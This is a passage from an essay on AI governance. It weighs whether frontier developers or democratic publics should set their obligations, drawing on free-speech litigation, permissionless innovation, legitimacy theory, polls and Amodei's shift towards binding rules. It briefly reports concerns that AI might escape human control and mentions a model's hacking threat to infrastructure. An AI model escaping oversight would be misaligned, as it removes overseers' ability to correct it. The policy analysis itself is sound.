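American courts have treated computer code as speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court agreed that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the law targeted what the program did rather than any idea it expressed. A limit on releasing weapon-capable models would also target function. Developers would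 also find it hard to argue that the billions of numbers in a trained model express an opinion.

A model's output looks more like speech, though courts have yet to settle whose speech it is. In July 2026 xAI challenged, on free-speech grounds, a Minnesota law banning "nudification" tools, which make realistic nude images of people from ordinary pictures. The judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026). xAI appealed. Reports differ on whether Minnesota can now enforce the ban. gen-ai.news' *Elon Musk’s xAI Blocks Minnesota’s Landmark Ban on AI Nudification Apps* (2026) announced in October that the company had blocked it. The free-speech objection deserves an answer even from people who despise the product. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) has no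 sympathy for such apps but still finds the law too broad.

The claim about compelled reports matters most for accountability, because a forum that cannot obtain information can judge very little. In its suit over AB 2013, xAI argues that California is forcing it to speak about how it builds its chatbot, Grok. The outcome depends largely on which test the courts apply:

- Under strict scrutiny, which xAI wants, California would have to show a compelling interest and a rule closely fitted to it.
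- Under intermediate scrutiny, which courts often apply to commercial speech, a substantial interest and a reasonable fit are enough.
- Under the test from *Zauderer* (1985), a state may require a business to disclose uncontroversial facts about what it sells if the duty is reasonable and not unduly burdensome.

In March a federal judge applied intermediate scrutiny and refused to suspend the law. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which heard the case on 18 November. Popular AI reports that one judge there asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. By 28 November the court had not ruled, and the law remained in force.

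Sokhansanj (2026) calls AB 2013 "modest on its face" in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*. The law covers twelve topics, including where the training data came from, whether it includes personal information and whether the developer bought it. But lawyers cited in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* say a broad victory for xAI could endanger other transparency laws, including future ones.

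Two other Ninth Circuit decisions suggest which disclosure duties courts might allow. In 2024 the court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and extremism, reasoning that the law forced companies to give opinions on contested subjects. In November 2026 it let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked requirements to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk (Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*). If courts treat AI similarly, a duty to publish a test score would be more likely to survive a legal challenge than a duty to publish the developer's view of catastrophic risk, which is often what outsiders most want to know.

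The claim is weaker as a moral argument than as a legal one. A good reason to forbid compelled speech is that nobody should have to profess what they don't believe, but a developer that lists its data sources isn't professing a belief. Stephany Kim of the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation that supports California in the case, argues that AI firms should not be the ones to decide what people can learn about their systems (Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*). The judge's question still needs an answer, because an official with unlimited power to demand reports could use it to harass a company for its politics. A law can reduce that danger by listing what developers must report. It can also have developers send sensitive results to a regulator in confidence, which would address the worry about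 rivals but not every constitutional objection.

### Permissionless innovation

Another defence of developers' freedom is that it produces good results. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), the policy analyst Adam Thierer argued that people should be free to try new technologies unless a regulator can make a compelling case that serious harm will follow, and that society can deal with most problems as they appear. He opposed the precautionary principle, under which innovators must first show that their product is safe, because he thought that planning around the worst case would prevent society from getting the best outcomes.

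Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and an early backer of OpenAI, made a similar case with the writer Greg Beato in *Superagency* (2025). They argue that releasing AI to many people in stages makes it safer, because developers learn from how people use it and can correct mistakes. Supporters of this outlook can disagree about particular companies. Fortune (2025) reported that Hoffman defended Anthropic when the White House accused the company of seeking "regulatory capture" (rules that favor it).

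David Sacks, who made that accusation, has become the most prominent opponent of new mandates. He was the White House AI adviser until March 2026 and now chairs the president's council on science and technology. In August he said that an AI agency would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that license American drivers. According to Kahn, he predicted "long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval" and a handicap against China, and called frontier AI "too powerful to centralize".

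In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development and for an antitrust exemption that would let rivals coordinate on safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him. Sacks replied that the companies were free to slow down, but should stop asking the government to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" (quoted in Constantin (2026), *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He added, "Stop pretending you need a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability" (Talking Points Memo, *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability*). Days later he called the idea that AI will drive humanity extinct a "hoax" (White, *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers*).

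Sacks told an interviewer that keeping products safe is a basic obligation which companies should not trade for legal favours, and he does not claim that developers may choose whom they answer to. He called transparency and audit standards a good idea, provided the auditors are independent of the AI companies (凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), a Chinese report citing Bloomberg). He objects to requiring approval before release and relies on liability instead. Josh Marshall, who dislikes Sacks, agrees in Talking Points Memo that liability is a key issue, because he thinks technology companies have spent 25 years leaving others to bear the costs of their products. But damages give a firm little reason to prevent a catastrophe far larger than its own worth, so liability is weakest against the harms that Amodei was warning about.

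Permissionless innovation works by trial and error, which requires errors that people can notice, survive and correct. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not one that thousands of people have downloaded. Some harms, such as an epidemic, also cannot be undone. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when a choice is irreversible and better information is coming, waiting has an extra value that ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out. Thierer himself accepts that precaution can be right when harm would be catastrophic or irreversible. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether AI poses such a threat. People who expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did, have more reason to trust trial and error. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make that comparison in *AI as Normal Technology*, published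 by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

Defenders reply that delay also does irreversible harm, because patients can die waiting for a cure. The history of medicine supports both sides. American regulators kept thalidomide off the market while it caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. The economist Sam Peltzman later estimated that the stricter drug law passed in response in 1962 had cut the number of new medicines by more than half, and that patients had lost more than they gained.

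Whether a review is worth the delay depends on how long it takes and how large the risk is. Suppose the public loses $2 billion for each month it waits for a useful model, so a three-month review costs $6 billion. If the review would halve the 0.1% risk of $2 trillion in harm from the earlier example, it would prevent $1 billion of expected harm, too little to justify the wait. A one-week review that halved the same risk would be worthwhile, because it would cost only about $0.5 billion. The three-month review would also be worthwhile if the original risk were 1%, because it would then prevent $10 billion of expected harm. These figures are invented and leave out the extra value of waiting that Arrow and Fisher identified, but they show why someone can take catastrophe seriously and still object to a slow agency.

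The same goes for the race with China. Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months, according to *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026). A three-month review that stopped all work would use up a third to a half of that lead. But a review of finished models need not stop work, because the developer can train the next model while officials examine the last. Kahn adds that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content.

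A burden of proof must also be possible to meet. In the weapon case, the best evidence of danger is the company's own test. If regulators must prove harm before they can demand that test, the company can preserve its freedom by withholding the results. A presumption in favour of liberty is therefore compatible with a duty to disclose serious dangers, and may even require one to work fairly. Ben Lorica, a data scientist who is wary of new regulation and puts a low probability on catastrophe, takes a similar view in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (2026). He prefers to rely on existing law, but would require developers to report serious incidents involving internal models and does not think they should "get to write their own rules".

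For most uses of AI, the presumption that developers may choose their own arrangements still applies. A student who trains a small model, or a firm that adapts one to sort invoices, imposes little risk on strangers, and mistakes are easy to correct. Regulators should have to give a good reason for imposing obligations on such people in advance. The same is true for much of what a frontier developer does, including how it prices its products and designs its chatbot's personality, unless those choices endanger someone.

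### Refusing to take part

Freedom of conscience supports a narrower but in some ways stronger claim, that people should not have to take part in what they believe is seriously wrong, even if the law permits it and most voters approve. A doctor may refuse to assist at an execution, and an engineer may refuse to work on weapons. Anthropic relied partly on this kind of claim when it refused in 2026 to accept the Pentagon's terms for using its models.

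It is less clear that a company has a conscience. In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), the Supreme Court let a family-owned chain of craft shops refuse on religious grounds to pay for certain contraceptives for its employees. The Court was interpreting a religious freedom statute, and it stressed that a few people who shared a faith controlled the company. A developer with thousands of shareholders cannot easily claim a shared conviction. But its founders and researchers have their own convictions, and if the law forces the company to do something, some of them will have to do it or resign.

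Conscience is a stronger justification for refusing to act than for acting on others. A chemist may refuse to make a poison, but she can't make it and cite her conscience to keep inspectors out. Similarly, a developer may sincerely believe it has a duty to release a model that will help cure disease, but a rule requiring it to explain the risks first doesn't force it to do anything it thinks is wrong. The case would be harder if the government demanded details of a model's ability to make weapons and the developer suspected that officials wanted to use them. The developer would then have a serious moral objection to reporting, because it could be taking part in something it thinks is wrong.

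Opponents of a mandate accept that developers are free to stop. Vice President JD Vance told developers, "If you're building Frankenstein, stop", as White reports. An agreement between rivals to stop together is different because it affects customers who had no part in it. Within days of Amodei's appeal, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally coordinating a slowdown at the expense of paying subscribers (Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026)). A developer that decides alone not to build a product deprives people only of something they had no right to demand. A government therefore needs a much stronger reason to make a developer build something its own people think is wrong than to make it explain, or hold back, something it has chosen to build.

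## The claim that only a democratic public may set the obligations

Even if developers have no right to refuse every obligation, someone other than the public could impose the obligations, such as insurers, a professional body, or a panel of scientists. People who say that only a democratic public may do so give three arguments: developers put strangers' lives at risk, they govern the people who use their models, and they hold unchecked power over others. These arguments support different kinds of rules, and someone can accept one argument while rejecting the others.

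### Risk without consent

The argument from risk has four premises:

1. A developer that releases a frontier model exposes people to a risk of death that they have not accepted.
2. Nobody may decide alone that strangers should bear such a risk.
3. Since no one can ask billions of people individually, the decision belongs to a procedure that gives everyone at risk an equal say.
4. Only a democratic public authority offers such a procedure.

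Suppose an AI release carries a one-in-a-million chance of death for each of the world's 8 billion people. An American takes about the same risk by driving a couple of hundred miles, so hardly anyone would change their plans because of it. Yet across 8 billion people, that risk amounts to 8,000 expected deaths.

An expected toll of 8,000 deaths can describe two very different dangers. If each person separately faces a one-in-a-million risk, as with a pollutant, close to 8,000 people will almost certainly die. If there is a one-in-a-million chance of a single catastrophe that kills everyone, most likely nobody dies, although the expected number is the same. The catastrophes that people fear from AI are mostly of the second kind. A company could take such a risk many times and still point to a perfect safety record.

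Critics can object that nobody has measured the risk. The one-in-a-million figure is invented, and serious people hold estimates far above and far below it. A model that speeds up medical research might also save more lives than it endangers, and if a rival has already released an equally capable model, one more release may add little danger. These objections concern the size of the net risk, but the company that profits from the release is still not a good sole judge of that. If the risk is negligible, as it is with a spreadsheet, the argument no longer applies because there is no need for a public vote.

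A broader objection is that most market choices affect other people without giving them a vote. A supermarket that opens beside a small grocer may ruin him without his having a say. But the grocer had no right to keep his customers, whereas people have a right not to be killed. This distinction also limits the argument, because workers who lose their jobs to AI are more like the grocer than like the victims of a weapon. Legislators who want to help those workers need a different justification.

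The law also lets firms impose physical risks on people without asking them. Driving kills about 40,000 people a year in the United States, five times the number in the example. Most people accept this partly because public bodies set the rules. Legislatures decide who may drive and how fast, regulators set crash standards, and courts decide what counts as careful driving when a statute is silent. A delivery company may not let its drivers run red lights, even if they are unusually skilled. The rules for flying are stricter, since an aviation authority must certify an airliner's design before the plane carries passengers.

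The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued in 2003 that exposing someone to a risk is permissible if it is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Cars roughly meet this test, since most of the people they endanger also benefit from them.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) extends the comparison to rarer and larger dangers. Before building a nuclear power plant, an operator must submit a "safety case", a structured argument that the plant will be acceptably safe. Regulators also approve rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments in advance. Belfield proposes that developers notify the government of their largest training runs, then submit risk assessments, and eventually obtain approval if the risks grow.

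The comparison with car regulation supports public control over how much risk is acceptable, but it does not show that officials must do the testing, because American carmakers certify their own cars against federal standards. It also makes AI regulators seem better informed than they are, since they have no equivalent of a century of road accidents to learn from.

Reasonable people would accept different bargains over risk. Offered better medicine in return for a tiny risk of catastrophe, a patient with an incurable disease may welcome a bargain that a healthy 25-year-old would refuse. This is a problem for the view that a developer should not decide alone but that not everyone needs an equal say, because it is enough that any reasonable person would accept the bargain. Hansson's principle can be read this way. A catastrophe cannot spare only those who refused the risk, so one level of risk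 has to apply to everybody, which is a good reason to choose it collectively.

The weakest premise is that a democratic authority gives the people at risk a say. The United States has about 340 million people, so only about 340 of the 8,000 expected deaths would be American. Congress would also decide for the other 96% of the world's people, who can't vote for it.

### Companies that govern their users

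Even a perfectly safe model raises a question about who may decide what it will do. People who use a chatbot or an image generator soon discover that it refuses some requests, such as a picture with a celebrity's face. Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, accepts that companies impose these limits partly to make their models safe, but argues that they are also using the models to govern people. The argument runs as follows:

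1. Developers make and enforce rules about what hundreds of millions of people can do with their models.
2. Making and enforcing such rules is a way of governing.
3. Those who govern need a right to do so, as well as good aims and fair procedures.
4. Only the people they govern can give them that right, through democratic institutions.

The philosopher Seth Lazar separates three tests that power over others must pass. The first is *what* the power is for, meaning whether it serves a good purpose, such as stopping a model from explaining how to make a poison. The second is *how* a company uses its power, including whether it publishes clear rules in advance, applies them consistently and lets people challenge its decisions. The third is *who* holds the power, and a company can fail this test while passing the other two.

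Lazar's example comes from the Covid pandemic. Health authorities wanted phone apps that could trace an infected person's contacts, but such apps worked well only if they used a Bluetooth system built by Apple and Google. The companies chose to protect privacy by keeping the data on people's phones, so the system could not support the tracing that health workers did by hand. Lazar leaves open whether this was the right balance between privacy and public health, but he argues that public health authorities in democracies should have made the decision.

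Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, explains why good results are not enough to justify power over others. People subject to such power risk wrongful interference, lose their equal standing, and collectively lose control over the terms on which they live. A sufficiently good result may outweigh these objections, but only if nothing comparable could have been achieved in a less objectionable way.

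The need for authorisation also gives Lazar a reason for disclosure apart from preventing accidents. He imagines a town that secretly appoints 100 litter constables and keeps no record of their names. A constable orders you to pick up some rubbish but cannot prove that he holds the office, so you have no reason to obey him. By the same reasoning, citizens must be able to find out whether those who govern them are doing so rightfully. A developer would have to explain its system of rules well enough for a reasonably competent citizen to judge it, though it would not have to explain every answer its model gives.

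Companies have tried to answer such complaints by improving their procedures. Meta created an Oversight Board that hears appeals about content Meta removes from its platforms and publishes the reasons for its decisions. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) writes that "procedural polish cannot substitute for public authorship". He thinks such procedures can improve how a company uses its power but cannot justify its having that power.

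In *Public Constitutional AI*, Abiri (2024) makes the same criticism of the constitution Anthropic uses to train its model Claude. An early version drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Apple's terms of service and a rival laboratory's rules. Anthropic also invited about 1,000 Americans to vote on principles or suggest their own, and it admitted the "outsized role" that developers play in choosing a model's values. Abiri objects that the company wrote the document for "humanity", which has no institutions for adopting or amending it. He would have each country teach its citizens about the subject, gather their proposals, let a smaller group draft a text, and put it to a referendum or an elected body. Developers would have to train their models on the result, or have strong incentives to.

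A developer can reply that its rules are just features of a product. A publisher that rejects a manuscript does not govern the author, who can take it elsewhere, and people can similarly switch to another chatbot. This is a good answer when several competitors have different rules, and Lazar agrees that low-stakes power needs little justification. The answer is weaker if a few companies with similar rules come to control how most people find information. A model that shifted each person's political views by a fraction of a percent could decide a close election, even though the shift would hardly matter to any one person.

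Developers can also say that their users consented when they accepted the terms of service. Lazar considers uninformed consent weak, and few people read the terms, which the company can usually change. OpenAI did not disclose how large GPT-4 was or what data it had used to train it. Consent still counts for something, since a novelist who subscribes to a chatbot knowing that it won't write sex scenes has little reason to complain about that limit. But users can't consent on behalf of strangers whom the model puts at risk.

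Some philosophers, including Richard Arneson, reject the premise that governing requires anything beyond good results. They think whoever would make the best rules should make them. Lazar disagrees, but anyone who accepts Arneson's view has to compare the actual competence of developers and governments, and cannot decide by asking whom the public elected.

Supporters of the argument may also not want its conclusion. If only the public may decide what a model says, elected politicians would be writing rules about political speech, and in the United States the First Amendment would probably bar such rules. Under a more cautious version, the law would guarantee users notice, reasons and an appeal, and forbid a short list of dangerous outputs, while companies decided the rest. The public would set fewer of the rules, but the government would stay out of editorial decisions, which seems a sensible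 tradeoff.

### Power that nobody checks

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people can be unfree even when nobody interferes with them. Imagine a slave whose kindly master lets him do as he likes. The slave meets no obstacles, but he remains a slave because the master could interfere at any moment. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, applies this idea to AI and sets out Pettit's definition, from which the argument starts:

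1. One party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices at will and with impunity.
2. Domination wrongs people even if the stronger party never uses its power badly.
3. Frontier developers have this kind of power over other people.
4. People escape it only if they share control over the rules that bind the powerful, and this requires public law.

If the argument is sound, a developer's good behaviour cannot make self-governance acceptable. A master who promises never to whip his slave makes the slave safer, but he can take back the promise. A developer is in the same position if it promises to hold back dangerous models but can rewrite that promise whenever it likes. Pettit's remedy, which he calls "antipower", is to give the weaker party some power over the stronger.

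Pettit counts only a more or less intentional attempt to worsen someone's choices as interference, so a developer that carelessly releases a model that could help make weapons endangers strangers without interfering with them. A developer comes closer to dominating a hospital that depends on its model, because it could cut off the service tomorrow. Even then it does not have complete impunity, since the hospital could sue for breach of contract, though the contract may let the developer end the service. The domination argument therefore works better for dependence than for catastrophes, where the risk argument is stronger.

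Lazar shares many of Pettit's worries but rejects his account of freedom. He argues that removing every possibility of arbitrary interference is impossible, since your neighbours could always gang up on you, and would be undesirable even if it were possible. He would instead reduce the *risk* of wrongful interference, so a developer that was very unlikely to abuse its power would wrong people less. Pettit's supporters can answer that even a low risk may do harm. Hamilton repeats Pettit's example of someone who praises a bad-tempered partner to avoid an outburst. Similarly, a hospital might keep quiet about a model's mistakes to stay on good terms with its supplier. How much this matters depends on how easily the hospital can switch suppliers.

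Public law can also create domination. Hamilton points out that a democratic majority may violate the freedom of some of its members, and that national rules leave multinational companies considerable latitude. A government with unchecked power over developers might only replace one dominating power with another, so a mandate that answers Pettit's complaint would need courts that can overrule the regulator.

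### How developers' promises score on these values

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, April 2026) tested six existing arrangements against values from political theory. Rost asked the same six questions of each arrangement and graded the answers as strong, adequate, strained or failing. One arrangement was the voluntary commitments of frontier developers, including those made at the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024, together with the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The table compares these commitments with two public regimes, the European Union's AI Act and the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) rules for medical devices containing AI.

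| Dimension and question | Voluntary commitments | FDA device rules | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy: do decision-makers give public reasons that people subject to them could accept? | Failing | Adequate | Strained |
| Accountability: can an independent forum get information, demand reasons and impose consequences? | Failing | Strong | Strained |
| Corrigibility: can outsiders correct or stop the AI system? | Strained | Strong | Adequate |
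| Non-domination: can affected people effectively contest decisions? | Failing | Adequate | Strained |
| Subsidiarity: does authority lie at the lowest level that works? | Strained | Adequate | Adequate |
| Resilience: would the arrangement survive the failure of one part? | Failing | Strained | Adequate |

Rost judges that developers fail on legitimacy because they define the risks, choose the tests and interpret the results themselves. On accountability, he cites Anthropic's May 2025 revision of its safety framework. Outside critics thought it weakened several commitments, but no outside body could demand a justification. The same revision counts against developers on non-domination, since Anthropic made it without consulting the people it might affect. Developers fail on resilience because no outside institution takes over if a company's safety team falls apart, as OpenAI's superalignment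 team did in 2024.

Rost graded corrigibility less harshly because several developers have delayed or restricted their own releases. He concedes that another reviewer could call it failing, since he found no institution that could compel them to. (The US government has since used export controls against Anthropic.) He also calls the subsidiarity grade borderline, because that value concerns levels of public authority and may not apply to private companies.

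These grades rest heavily on one person's judgement. Rost devised the framework and applied it without a second rater, although he published his criteria so that others could check them. Under those criteria, an arrangement fails on legitimacy if private actors hold quasi-governmental power without democratic authorisation. Developers' promises fail that test almost by definition, so the legitimacy grade cannot be independent evidence that democratic authorisation is necessary. The accountability grade is more informative, because anyone can check whether an outside body could question Anthropic's revision.

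Another weakness of the comparison between regimes is that frontier models are both the most capable systems in the sample and the ones with the weakest institutions. Rost acknowledges that six cases cannot separate these two causes. The table also gives little support to the view that a public origin is enough. An elected parliament passed the EU AI Act, yet Rost found it strained on legitimacy, accountability and non-domination. By early 2025, only three of the 27 member states had designated both of the national authorities it requires. Much of its detail also depends on unelected technical standards bodies.

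### How much the public must take part

When technology companies talk about "democratising AI", they often mean that more people should be able to use it. New Global Politics objects that access is at best a partial form of democracy, because democracy also needs a fair and equal way of making decisions together.

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich opposes a different version, in which more people take part directly in more decisions about AI. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, raises five objections:

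- The call has weak foundations, because it does not answer to any real demand for legitimacy.
- It duplicates institutions that already exist.
- Participation uses up resources, and this leads to injustices of its own.
- The public has moral blind spots, so broad participation creates new moral problems.
- More participation is the wrong kind of remedy for the injustices that people hope it will cure.

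These objections apply much more strongly to some public mandates than to others. Abiri's plan for citizens to draft a constitution for AI would be expensive and would duplicate some of what legislatures do. Elected legislators pass a statute such as California's SB 53 and officials enforce it, so it needs no new assembly. Himmelreich himself wants to make administrative and executive bodies more democratic, so he does not side with developers who want to write their own rules. *Power to the People?* (2022), a study more favorable to participation in AI, also leaves some decisions to democratic institutions and laws.

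His objection about legitimacy conflicts more directly with Lazar and Abiri, who think that developers' power over users needs democratic authorisation. Even if they are right, an ordinary law could provide that authorisation. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) reply to sceptics more generally. They reject eight common arguments against democratising AI as misconceptions, but allow that it may have real drawbacks.

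The old objection that voters are ignorant seems especially strong for AI, because few voters could say how a laboratory tests a model for dangerous knowledge of biology. The philosopher Jason Brennan argued in *Against Democracy* (2016) that people have a right to competent decisions, and that an uninformed electorate violates it. *The urban right to AI* (2026), which concerns AI in public spaces, answers the objection by having residents choose the aims, the constraints and the acceptable risks, and experts work within those limits. Without understanding the biology test, a voter can still have a view on whether a better chatbot is worth a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe.

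The division is less clear in practice, because whoever designs the test partly decides what counts as dangerous. People are also bad at thinking about very small probabilities. But knowing more does not by itself give someone the right to decide for others, as the philosopher David Estlund argued in *Democratic Authority* (2008). A doctor knows more than her patient about an operation but still needs the patient's permission to perform it.

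### Which public?

A democratic public cannot decide by vote who belongs to it, because someone would first have to decide who may vote. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. The two main proposals for solving it give different answers for AI.

The all-affected principle, like Grant and Keohane's participation model, gives a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects. Erman and Furendal apply it to AI in *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, arguing that the people AI affects should choose the goals of its governance together and on equal terms, directly or through representatives. The political theorist Robert Goodin showed in 2007 that the principle gives nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything. Nobody can tell whom a decision will affect until they know which options are open and which one wins, so the safe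 course is to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect. This is absurd for a parking tax, but a model that might help start a pandemic could affect nearly everyone.

Under the all-subjected principle, only people who must obey the rules should have a say in them. This keeps the electorate to a manageable size. Americans would vote on American AI law because it binds them, while a Kenyan who has never used a chatbot would get no vote, however much AI endangers her. But if developers govern their users, as Lazar believes, a user in India is subject to a Californian company's rules and should have a say in those.

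The choice of principle therefore depends on the reason for wanting a mandate. People who worry about catastrophic risk need the all-affected principle, which points towards a global public. The argument about governing users fits the all-subjected principle, and countries can act on it separately by regulating the models that companies offer to their residents. Abiri doubts that any single global settlement would be accepted everywhere, and suggests that one country or city could write basic rules and others could add their own. This would work for what a chatbot says about religion but would do little about weapons, because a German ban on a model cannot protect Germans from someone who uses it abroad.

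No existing body represents everyone at risk. Erman and Furendal warn that developers cannot represent them either, since nobody has authorised developers to speak for anyone else. Promoting democratic values such as transparency does not make a company a representative. Erman and Furendal contrast developers with the Red Cross, which has a mandate under the Geneva Conventions to monitor how states carry out humanitarian law. Belfield suggests that the United States and its allies could develop frontier AI jointly. Such a project might be more legitimate than one led by a technology company or a single state, but it would still exclude most of humanity.

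Taken strictly, the claim that only those at risk may set the rules excludes an American statute as well as self-governance, because Congress answers to only some of the people at risk. The arguments better support the comparative claim that Congress has more right to set the rules than a company's board, since it answers to at least some of them. Its right would be stronger if its law made developers share dangerous findings with other governments and let foreign victims sue. People abroad would then have some protection and access to a court, though they still could not vote for Congress.

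### What people tell pollsters

Surveys show wide support for public rules, but their results depend on the question. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, surveyed 3,128 American adults in April and May 2025. Asked to choose, 80% said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, while 9% said it should put speed first even if that meant fewer rules.

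The same survey asked who should write the rules for companies that develop AI, and the answers were less one-sided. Fifty-four per cent said the US government should, 53% said companies should agree on a shared set, and 16% said each company should write its own. These total more than 100%, so many people must have picked more than one answer. Few respondents wanted each company to set its own terms, but about half were open to rules written by the industry together, which is also a form of self-governance.

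Support for regulation extends well beyond the United States. Researchers at the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. Seventy per cent thought AI needed regulation, and about three-quarters wanted international law to play a part in it. People who would have no vote on an American statute thus seem to want rules that reach beyond one country.

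None of this proves that a public mandate would be legitimate. In the sociological sense, which Abiri uses, power is legitimate if the people subject to it believe it is rightful, and surveys are decent evidence of that belief. But people can believe that power is rightful when it is not. Abiri describes research in China in which respondents regarded government policies, even online censorship, as more legitimate when officials followed legal forms. A majority of Americans could likewise approve of a law that treated developers unfairly or ignored the safety of foreigners.

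A survey also differs from a vote. Respondents answer in seconds, hear no opposing case and do not have to live with the result, and a pollster can change their answers by mentioning China or a child's death. An election or a statute has authority because the losing side can also accept the procedure behind it and later try to reverse the outcome. Even then, the claim that a majority should decide is a moral premise that no poll can establish, because hearing that most people agree with it will not persuade anyone who doubts it.

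The public prefers government rules, but most American adults doubt that the government will regulate AI effectively. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults in August 2024, 58% worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% worried more that it would go too far. Sixty-two per cent had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use it responsibly.

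## Whether developers know too much, and governments too little, for public rules

Most Americans in the Pew survey doubted that their government would regulate AI effectively. That doubt supports another argument for letting developers set their own obligations. The argument is that good rules for AI depend on detailed knowledge of how models behave, which goes out of date within months. Developers have this knowledge and governments mostly don't, so developers should write the rules, even if the public has the better moral claim to do so.

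California's experience in 2024 gives the argument some support. The legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, on the assumption that the most capable models would take the most computing power to train. In September, the month the governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI released o1, which gave better answers partly because it spent more computing power on each one. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that a smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding but almost certainly fell below the threshold. The paper adds that even counting the operations is hard, because it is unclear whether a developer should include failed training runs or the computing power used to generate training data.

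### Hayek and Collingridge

The economist Friedrich Hayek made the best-known version of the argument in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), an essay against central economic planning. He held that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among millions of people, and that much of it concerns temporary circumstances, such as which machine is idle. Nobody can gather it in one office before it changes, but prices let people act on it anyway. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and manufacturers use less of it, though few of them have heard of the mine. By the same reasoning, an official in Washington can't know which safety test is worth running on a particular model this month, but the engineers who trained the model might.

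Hayek's argument for leaving decisions to people with local knowledge helps developers less than it seems to. In his example, manufacturers save tin because they pay for it, but a developer is not charged for exposing strangers to the risk of a pandemic. Much of the relevant knowledge is also held by people other than developers. Virologists know which steps in making a pathogen most amateurs fail at, and intelligence agencies may know who is trying. A developer that decides alone therefore has some of the same problems as a central planner. Hayek also accepted, in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), that laws may restrict poisonous substances if the benefits exceed the costs.

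David Collingridge described a related problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what its effects will be. By the time they know, they depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. His example was an early twentieth-century British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the worst problem was the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads. This problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, applies to developers as well as governments, since neither can foresee the effects. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that people can easily reverse when they learn more.

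### Why Amodei changed his position

Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* explains why Anthropic at first wanted the law to require only disclosure. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 the company could see that AI might one day escape human control or help people make biological weapons, but not what form these risks would take, how to test for them or how to reduce them. A detailed law might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. So Anthropic favoured laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures, test results and serious incidents, and it expected legislators to use that evidence later to write more precise rules.

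Amodei cites Anthropic's experience with its own safety framework in support. He reports that when the company set itself a fixed list of requirements for future models, those that mattered little were likely to take up 95% of the effort, and the list left out some of the biggest risks. A company can revise its framework quickly, but a legislature may need years to amend a law.

He now thinks that "the risks are clearly here". His main evidence is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that showed how seriously frontier models could threaten banks, infrastructure and national security through hacking. He expects biological risks to follow soon, and perhaps serious risks from AI systems that act on their own. He therefore wants binding rules, including government power to block dangerous models.

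Even in his earlier position, Amodei wanted a public authority to make disclosure compulsory, so he was not supporting self-governance. His account of the safety framework also weakens the claim that developers know what the rules should be, since Anthropic's experts failed to predict the important risks too. But it does show that developers can correct their mistakes faster than legislators.

The change also came late, a problem Collingridge would have recognised. By June 2026, Amodei writes, AI was producing most of the code at major AI companies, and he worries that the first serious policies are at least a year behind the technology. He admits that he asked for so little partly out of ignorance and partly because few policymakers would have accepted more. Much of the evidence that changed his mind came from a model his own company had built. A less candid developer might have withheld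 it, leaving officials to believe that it was still too early to act.

### Knowing the risk and deciding whether to take it

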